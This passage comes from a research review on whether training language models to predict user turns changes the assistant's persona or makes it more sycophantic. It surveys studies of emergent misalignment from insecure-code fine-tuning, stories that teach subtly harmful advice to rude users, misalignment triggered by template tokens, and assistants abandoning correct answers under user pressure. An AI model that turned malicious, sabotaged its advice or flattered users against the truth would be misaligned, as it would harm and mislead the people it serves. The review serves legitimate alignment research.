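| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on topics they didn't cover. Documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect that post-training reversed, leaving that model better behaved than the ordinary one. But when the researchers added documents about badly behaved AIs only in the last 1% of base training, the model still made more misaligned choices than the ordinary one after post-training (43% against 34%). The timing of the text seems to matter as well as its content.

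These models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once. Scores for personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness hardly differed between the models. Learning how AIs behave in a crisis seems to have changed what the models did in a crisis but not their personality.

### Predicting harmful text by other people

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* varies the loss on other people's text in two comparisons and then examines the assistant. The researchers took 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents. Each comment follows a special assistant token and is a first-person judgment of the preceding text, based on a written list of values. These documents look a little like chats, with someone else's words followed by a marker and the Assistant's response.

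The comments shaped the later chat assistant. At the larger of two scales, the model that saw them throughout pre-training made risky choices in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. The researchers also removed every post-training example that cited certain articles in the list of values. The model trained on the comments still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited them.

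The first comparison is between two models whose training data contained no comments. Both received the same documents, but one had a loss mask on every document that a classifier had rated as harmful, about 5.5% of the tokens. After identical post-training, both assistants prioritized learning and creativity in the dilemmas. Training a model to predict 27.6 billion tokens of harmful text therefore didn't visibly change what its assistant valued most, although a ranking of values could miss smaller differences.

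In the second comparison, at a smaller scale, the researchers kept the loss on the Assistant's comments but masked the loss on the harmful documents around them. The resulting assistant followed the written values only about as well as a model trained with no comments, whereas masking should have helped if predicting harmful text made the Assistant worse. Perhaps the model has to learn to predict harmful text before comments on it can teach much. The masked model also had less training overall, and each version had only one run.

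Rewriting the comments in the third person also removed most of the benefit. The model apparently learned more about the Assistant from first-person comments than from similar judgements written in someone else's voice.

Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI made their models less misaligned, while masking harmful documents in general had little visible effect here. The two studies used different filters and tests, but they suggest that a model learns more about its assistant persona from text about AIs than from examples of people behaving badly. This makes it less likely that a model will become rude or cruel just from predicting rude or cruel users.

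### People who resemble the Assistant

Training on stories with no AI characters can change how the assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

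Traits that the characters never state can also transfer. In another set of stories, the adviser gave friendly, correct advice about spreadsheets, but the adviser's body language suggested a dislike of them. A version of Kimi-K2.6 trained on these stories became less likely to pick spreadsheet tasks when offered a choice.

These results remove one objection to carry-over, because traits passed from a character to the Assistant even when the text didn't describe an AI. But the stories were the assistant's replies to requests for a story, and the loss covered only those replies, so the traits didn't carry over from another role's turn.

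The Assistant also picked up more from some characters than others. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained Assistant was more likely to talk about bees, but it talked about crows more often when a system prompt gave it a dismissive persona.

A typical user asks for help, which is a different role from the Assistant's. If traits carry over more from speakers whose role resembles the Assistant's, most users should have little influence on its persona, and those who explain things or correct the Assistant should have more. Researchers could test this by training on two sets of user turns, one from people asking questions and one from people offering expertise.

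The sabotage stories may already provide a partial test of whether the Assistant also learns traits from the rude character who asks for help. The loss covered that character's insults as well as the adviser's replies, but the published measure counts only harmful advice. Researchers could also count how often the trained Assistant insults its user.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour described earlier, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) found the same effect after training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts, including one about what the model would do if it ruled the world. The version trained on insecure code gave malicious or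 unethical answers 17.7% of the time.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. The most influential feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

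In pre-training text, this "toxic persona" feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This adds to the earlier evidence that the model uses some of the same features for the Assistant and for other speakers.

These experiments don't show that users' traits would carry over to the assistant. The bad text was in the assistant's turns, so using the feature there helped the model predict it. A model learning to predict abusive users could use the feature only during user turns. But measuring the feature could be a sensitive test for carry-over, because it became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers.

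OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up looks at the features that became less active after training on bad advice. Several represent answers and advice in ordinary text, including supportive advice based on personal experience. Restoring the strongest one brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1%. But suppressing these features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. If user-token loss only weakened the Assistant's usual features, it might make replies less helpful or change their tone without making them malicious.

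Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless human-written text. Training on human writing may therefore disturb an assistant even when the content is harmless. But the incoherence makes this result hard to interpret, and the human text replaced the Assistant's replies.

There is better evidence that traits carry over in the other direction, from the Assistant to the user. In Nguyen's coin test, training on harmful advice shifted the predicted coin toss even though the user turns in the training data were ordinary and harmless. Across six models, harmful tasks tended to affect the prediction more when the Assistant had a stronger preference against them, with a correlation of 0.62.

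In OLMo 3.1, this bias appeared during preference training on chat replies, but not in a parallel version of the model whose preference data compared answers to reasoning problems. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore keep the speakers fairly separate, while later training on how the Assistant should behave may let its preferences spread to the other speakers.

### What the user asked for

User text that is excluded from the loss can still affect the Assistant. Training on insecure code normally causes broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which the replies contained the same code but the user's message explicitly asked for it, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The request makes the code evidence that the Assistant follows instructions, rather than evidence that it is malicious or incompetent.

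With this technique, called inoculation prompting, the model still learns the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out the misalignment, and even a prompt about writing secure code brought out some of it. The system prompt used in training had mostly affected which later prompts brought out the misalignment.

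Masked user text could even work against carry-over. In the proposed training set, rude users get polite replies. A polite reply to an insult is evidence that the Assistant is patient, so masked training on this data might make it more patient than training on polite conversations would. Adding loss on user tokens might then make it less polite by training the model to write rude messages. If these two effects cancelled out, the unmasked model would be as polite as one trained on polite users, and only a comparison with a masked model trained on the same rude users would reveal them.

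### Tokens that every conversation shares

A model trained on bad advice about money might also give bad advice on other topics because every conversation starts with the same few tokens. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that a model can attach what it learns to the chat template. In most of the models they tested, a default system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn come before the user's first words. If training attaches bad behaviour to those tokens, it can affect the answer to any question.

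Researchers trained models on incorrect financial advice, then replaced ten tokens in different parts of the prompt with similar ones. They scored the models' answers to general questions from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Changing the opening tokens raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 39.7 to 73.2. Changing tokens in the user's question instead lowered it slightly, to 36.7.

They then left the text unchanged and used values from the model before fine-tuning to replace only the stored activity that later tokens retrieve from the opening ones. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose to 86.5, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 40.8 to 90.4. This is strong evidence that the opening tokens helped cause the misalignment in these two models.

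Something similar could happen with user-token loss. The model uses the opening tokens to predict the user's first message, and it can use them again when it writes the reply. If learning to predict users ties a habit to those tokens, the habit would be available to the Assistant too. The marker that opens the assistant's turn might still cause the model to ignore the habit.

In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, misalignment depended on the tokens between the user's message and the reply. Those tokens come after the user's first message, so a habit learned from predicting that message can't depend on them. Carry-over might therefore be more likely in some model families than others.

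Zhao and colleagues found that style can also spread this way. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions with a single name or term, its answers to general questions averaged 17 words. Restoring the stored activity of the opening tokens raised the average to 253 words. Many users write short messages, so brevity would be a good trait to check for in an assistant trained with user-token loss. If its replies became shorter, researchers could copy in the opening tokens' stored activity from a model trained without that loss and see whether the difference disappeared.

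### When characters become less consistent

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at playing characters in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four models play 100 personas and rate 30 statements about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each persona rated each statement ten times. They tested each model before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code.

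Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before training and 73% afterwards, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The personas' average answers also moved 70% further apart across the four models, so the personas didn't simply merge into one, at least in their answers.

They did become less consistent. Costa and Vicente define consistency as

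R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers)

R fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Much of the loss therefore came from fine-tuning itself. In the ICML 2026 abstract, which covers a slightly different set of models, Costa and Vicente report a 65% drop for insecure code and only a partial loss for secure code.

They also looked inside Qwen3-235B and measured how many directions the differences between 1,000 personas occupied:

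PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. Four directions with equal variation give a PR of 4. If one has a variation of 9 and the other three have 1 each, the PR falls to about 1.7. The model trained on insecure code had a lower PR than the other two versions, especially in its last layers. Its personas gave more extreme answers, but internally they differed from each other along fewer directions.

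These tests had the Assistant play every persona on request, so they don't show what happens to a character under the user label. But the loss of consistency after harmless training is a problem for any test of carry-over, because if a model answers differently each time, one surprising remark about having a sister may be noise. Researchers would need to repeat each question many times and compare the rates of such remarks.

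If user-token loss helps preserve the model's ability to play other characters, as suggested earlier, it might reduce this damage. Giving the same questionnaire to masked and unmasked models would show whether it does.

### Which results apply to user turns?

The next table shows how closely the main experiments resemble training on user turns. The third column shows whether a marker separates the other speaker's text from the Assistant's.

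| Experiment | Other text | Marker between speakers? | Loss on the other text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | Descriptions of chatbots | No | Yes | The model sometimes adopts the described habit |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AIs | No | Yes | The AI persona makes different choices |
| *Story Imprinting* | Stories about human advisers | No | Yes | The Assistant adopts some of the advisers' habits |
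| Requested insecure code | Users' requests | Yes | Usually not | Misalignment no longer spreads broadly |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Harmful documents with the Assistant's comments | Yes | With and without | The Assistant follows its values less well without the loss |

The experiments with the clearest transfer of traits have no marker between the speakers. In the only experiment in the table that has a marker and varies the loss, predicting the other text helped the Assistant. That result is far from conclusive, because it comes from pre-training and the documents' writers weren't talking to the Assistant. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the Assistant copies whatever the model learns to predict.

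The results on descriptions of AIs probably apply to the small part of user text that concerns the assistant. A dataset in which thousands of users call the assistant a friend, or insist that it is conscious, could plausibly change how it describes itself. The results are less likely to apply to users' remarks about their own jobs and families, because those remarks describe someone the template clearly marks as the user.

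The finding about requested code applies most directly because it involves user turns, but it concerns what users reveal about the Assistant's replies and doesn't depend on training the model to predict user turns. Traits could carry over from users through the shared "toxic persona" feature or the template's opening tokens, but no one has shown either mechanism transferring a trait from a user turn to the Assistant.

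Traits therefore seem able to carry over from user turns, but the effect is likely to be weaker than in these experiments. Carry-over is most plausible when many users show the same trait, the Assistant's replies give little evidence about that trait either way, and the users write in a role close to the Assistant's. Ordinary chat data rarely meets all three conditions, because users vary widely and most of them are asking for help.

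## Does predicting users make a model more sycophantic?

An assistant can become more sycophantic without picking up any of the user's traits, by guessing what the user believes and letting that guess affect its answer. Training on user turns improves such guesses, so it could change sycophancy even if the model otherwise keeps the two roles separate.

No published experiment isolates the effect of predicting user turns on sycophancy. Researchers know much more about the other causes of sycophancy, which any such experiment would have to rule out.

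### Two ways it could go

Suppose someone asks which of two diets is healthier, and their wording hints that they favour the worse one. A model trained on user turns should be better at predicting that this person will defend the worse diet. That prediction could bias the Assistant's answer toward that diet, since the same network produces both. Alternatively, this training could help the model keep the user's view separate from its own.

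A simple formula shows the difference. Let g be the Assistant's log-odds of giving the right answer when it knows nothing about the user. Let u be the log-odds the model gives to the user believing the wrong answer, and w the influence of that belief on the reply:

log-odds of the right answer = g − w · u

With g = 2, w = 0.5 and u = 1, the Assistant answers correctly 82% of the time. If training makes the model more certain what the user believes, raising u to 4, accuracy falls to 50%. If training also reduces w to 0.1, accuracy rises to 83%.

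If a model's prediction of the user's views influences its own answers, sycophancy should rise with λ. As in the earlier toy case, the effect should be small when the message already reveals the user's view. If better predictions instead help the model separate the user's views from its own, it should get better at writing the user's opinion under the user label while agreeing with it less under the assistant label.

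### When a model can guess the user's view

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people. With these conversations as context, models reflected a person's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately, as we would expect if a model's predictions about a user influence its answers. Adding a memory profile of the user also made replies more affirming, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

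But a model doesn't always need an accurate guess about the user to become more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that invite agreement, and counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Putting a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly, so personal material in general seems to encourage agreement.

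According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a user's stated opinion reaches the last token of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves an answer, then biases the retrieval. An opinion the model predicts the user holds might affect the answer in the same way, but the experiments used only stated opinions.

There is also some support for the possibility that predicting users makes a model less sycophantic. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) prompted models to state their assumptions about the user. These assumptions correlated with sycophancy, and steering the internal directions that represented them reduced sycophancy. The paper suggests that models follow the norms of conversation between people, although users expect something different from an AI. Training on messages that real people sent to chatbots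 might correct those assumptions.

These experiments all change the information or assumptions a model uses during a conversation, and none trains it to predict users. They show that a model's representation of the user can affect its answers, but not whether user-token loss would strengthen or weaken that effect.

### The user's word against the assistant's

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, measured the pull of the user label itself, with no social pressure and no right answer. In their test, the user and the assistant make conflicting statements about the same things. The user might say that the chair is green and the assistant that it is yellow, and then the user asks for the chair's colour. A second version assigns numbers to letters. Each speaker has the last word equally often, so a model that always repeats the latest statement gets a neutral score.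 The score is

bias = (N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

where N counts the answers that match each speaker. It runs from −1, always siding with the assistant, to +1, always siding with the user.

They tested 26 commercial and 26 open-weight models on 2,988 conversations. The scores below follow from the shares of answers they published.

| Model | Letters and numbers | Objects and colours |
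|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +0.86 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | +0.71 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +0.36 | +0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | +0.53 | +0.95 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, base | +0.17 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Instruct | +0.32 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | −0.03 | +0.51 |

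Pan and colleagues conclude that most instruction-tuned models favour the user, while base and reasoning models are close to neutral. The Llama models fit this pattern well, but the 32B Qwen models fit it less well because the base model already leans towards the user on colours and the reasoning version leans as far as the Instruct one.

A model can also score as neutral because it ignores who is speaking, rather than because it weighs both speakers equally. In 88 of 100 sampled reasoning traces, QwQ-32B treated the task as finding the latest value, regardless of who had stated it.

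To find the cause, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in several ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, increased the pull towards the user with both human-preference datasets they tried. Supervised fine-tuning on three sets of worked reasoning problems reduced it.

A few hundred steps of DPO also shifted the bias towards the user or the assistant, depending on whose statement was the preferred answer. Training on colours changed the results for numbers and vice versa, and the shift extended to realistic debates about philosophy and public policy. Scores for maths, knowledge and instruction following barely changed.

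The DPO results show that a model can learn to side with users from training on the assistant's replies alone. DPO compares two replies to the same prompt, so the probability of the prompt cancels out and the model gets no training in predicting the user.

The supervised runs are less clear, because the description of their settings doesn't mention a loss mask. Pan and colleagues suggest that masking roles differently is one possible source of bias, but they didn't vary the mask. The eight base models don't settle whether masking is responsible. They are mostly near neutral, which could be because pre-training counts every speaker's words, or because a base model has had little reason to treat the user and assistant labels differently.

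This bias differs from sycophancy, since neither speaker is right about the chair. A dataset designed to reduce sycophancy lowered the bias only slightly.

### Before and after preference training

Early studies reached different conclusions about whether sycophancy comes from pre-training or from human feedback. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) neither added to this tendency nor removed it. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that sycophancy increased with both model size and instruction tuning in Google's PaLM models.

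Sharma and colleagues made the best-known case against human feedback in 2023. They found sycophancy in five assistants. They also found that people often preferred well-written sycophantic replies, and that the models developers train to predict such preferences often scored those replies higher. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that Sharma and colleagues saw two kinds of sycophancy increase during RLHF: praising work because the user likes it, and repeating a user's mistake.

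*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three models whose developers had released a checkpoint from each stage of training. The three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, how often it sided with the user's opinion (where 50% is neutral), and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
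|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
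| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3's opinions, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

Human approval may still have influenced training earlier, because much of the supervised fine-tuning data was written by other companies' models that had already been through preference training.

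Yang and colleagues also used a sycophancy direction, similar to a persona vector, to score the training data. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning. However, they scored only the assistant's turns in chat data, so the analysis leaves out the user turns that user-token loss would train the model to predict.

### Deferring and giving in

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use one word for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five families. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" either before the question or in a second message after the model had answered. They then separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far the claim moved it:

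lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and another answer 0.2. Its lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio between them, is 1.1. A user's claim that cuts this lead by 1.5 would change the model's answer. The same cut would still leave a model that started at 0.95 and 0.01 with a lead of about 3.1. The second model would look less sycophantic, although the claim moved both equally. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, so counting changed answers can make a post-trained model seem more resistant than it is.

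Every base model already deferred to claims placed before the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this order. Part of the effect was priming, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it.

The tendency to give in after an objection developed differently during training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base. Tülu 3 was worst after supervised fine-tuning and improved with preference training, while OLMo 2 got worse at each stage. Post-trained models gave in even more often when the user named an alternative answer, adopting it in 61% to 100% of cases. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic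 agreement in language models* likewise found that bare objections work through a different mechanism from stated opinions.

These base models seem less likely to change their answers than those Yang and colleagues tested, which often gave up correct answers. But Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, including arguments and citations, rather than a bare objection. A base model might also keep its answer just because it tends to repeat what it has already written.

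These results suggest that training on user tokens isn't enough to make a model give in, because base models have had extensive training in predicting other speakers and mostly don't give in. Deference to claims is harder to rule out as an effect of user-token loss, because it is already present after pre-training, which includes predicting every speaker's words.

### What raters and rubrics reward

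Human preference data rewards flattery less than the usual explanation implies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored replies in three large preference datasets for how much they agreed with the user. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than the rejected reply was. Chatbot Arena had a gap of 8.6 percentage points and HH-RLHF one of 10.6, but for Community Alignment it was only 1.5. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

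There were exceptions. When users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the reply they like. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising for preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies a model already produces. A weak average preference for sycophancy can therefore understate the risk, because optimisation favours the highest-scoring replies.

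Automated judges can also push a model towards sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model using a judge whose scoring instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

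### The user's reply as feedback

Developers can use a user's next message to train a model in two ways. User-token loss trains the model to predict the message. Other methods treat the message as feedback on the assistant's reply and adjust how the model replies, without training it to predict the message.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a method of the second kind. Let x be the conversation so far, y the assistant's reply and o the user's next message. The model calculates the probability of each token in its reply twice, once normally and once with o added to the prompt as a "future user message" to guide the answer. The training signal for token i is

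A_i = log p(y_i | x, o, earlier reply tokens) − log p(y_i | x, earlier reply tokens)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." If seeing the complaint lowers the model's probability of the first unwanted word from 0.4 to 0.1, A_i is about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely.

The instruction to use the message as guidance is essential, because predicting complaints and learning from them are different skills. If the model treated a complaint only as evidence about the reply before it, a bad reply would become more probable, since complaints usually follow bad replies.

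Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 49.3% to 51.9%, with smaller gains in instruction following and knowledge. In another test, Qwen3-4B quickly adapted to a simulated user's preferred style. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its replies to the original model's over 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model changed its style to match.

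None of the main benchmarks measured sycophancy, a serious gap because the method learns from whatever users say. Suppose the Assistant correctly says that Canberra is Australia's capital and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." If the model favours Sydney after seeing that message, training will make it more likely to say Sydney to the next person who asks. This could happen fairly often, since in tests by Yao and colleagues a wrong suggestion in the prompt changed post-trained models' correct answers 12% to 52% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may encourage misleading replies and that the method can't distinguish good feedback from bad on its own.

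Earlier methods turn comments into rewards, train on replies revised after feedback, or pair the replies from before and after feedback for preference training. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies the hindsight idea to agents and scores the feedback tokens as well as the agent's actions, but the feedback comes from the agent's environment, not a user.

The assistant that Zeng and colleagues trained combines prediction with feedback by revising its draft until it predicts a satisfied user. With the prediction loss, the overlap between predicted and actual replies on coding tasks rose from 14% to 44%, but it stayed at about 13% when the model trained on the reward alone. The loss also raised task scores, so predicting the user evidently didn't harm the answers.

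That is reassuring only for users who know what they want. Predicted replies are classed as satisfied or dissatisfied using a fixed list of phrases, without checking whether the assistant's answer is right. In maths, 96% of the simulated user's replies to wrong answers were classed as dissatisfied, compared with 20% of replies to right ones, because this user could tell whether the work was correct. With a user who confidently believed something false, the same procedure could lead the assistant to revise a correct draft into a wrong one before the user had objected. Giving the simulated user a few false beliefs would test this directly.

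### Separating the mask from the reward

The evidence shows that rewards and preference data can make a model side with users, and that supervised fine-tuning often makes it sycophantic before preference training begins. It doesn't show whether predicting user turns contributes. The experiment proposed earlier could test this by comparing masked and unmasked models before and after the same preference training.

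That experiment should measure how much users influence the model as well as how often its answers change. If user-token loss reduces overfitting, it might also make the model less overconfident, and its answers would then change more often even if users had no more influence on it.

The test should also include users who are right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that system prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less willing to accept well-supported information. The two declines were closely correlated, at 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open-weight ones. An unmasked model that agreed less with mistaken users might therefore be less willing to accept any correction. If it also accepted good corrections as readily as the masked model, that would be much better evidence that learning to predict users had helped it keep their views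 separate from its own.
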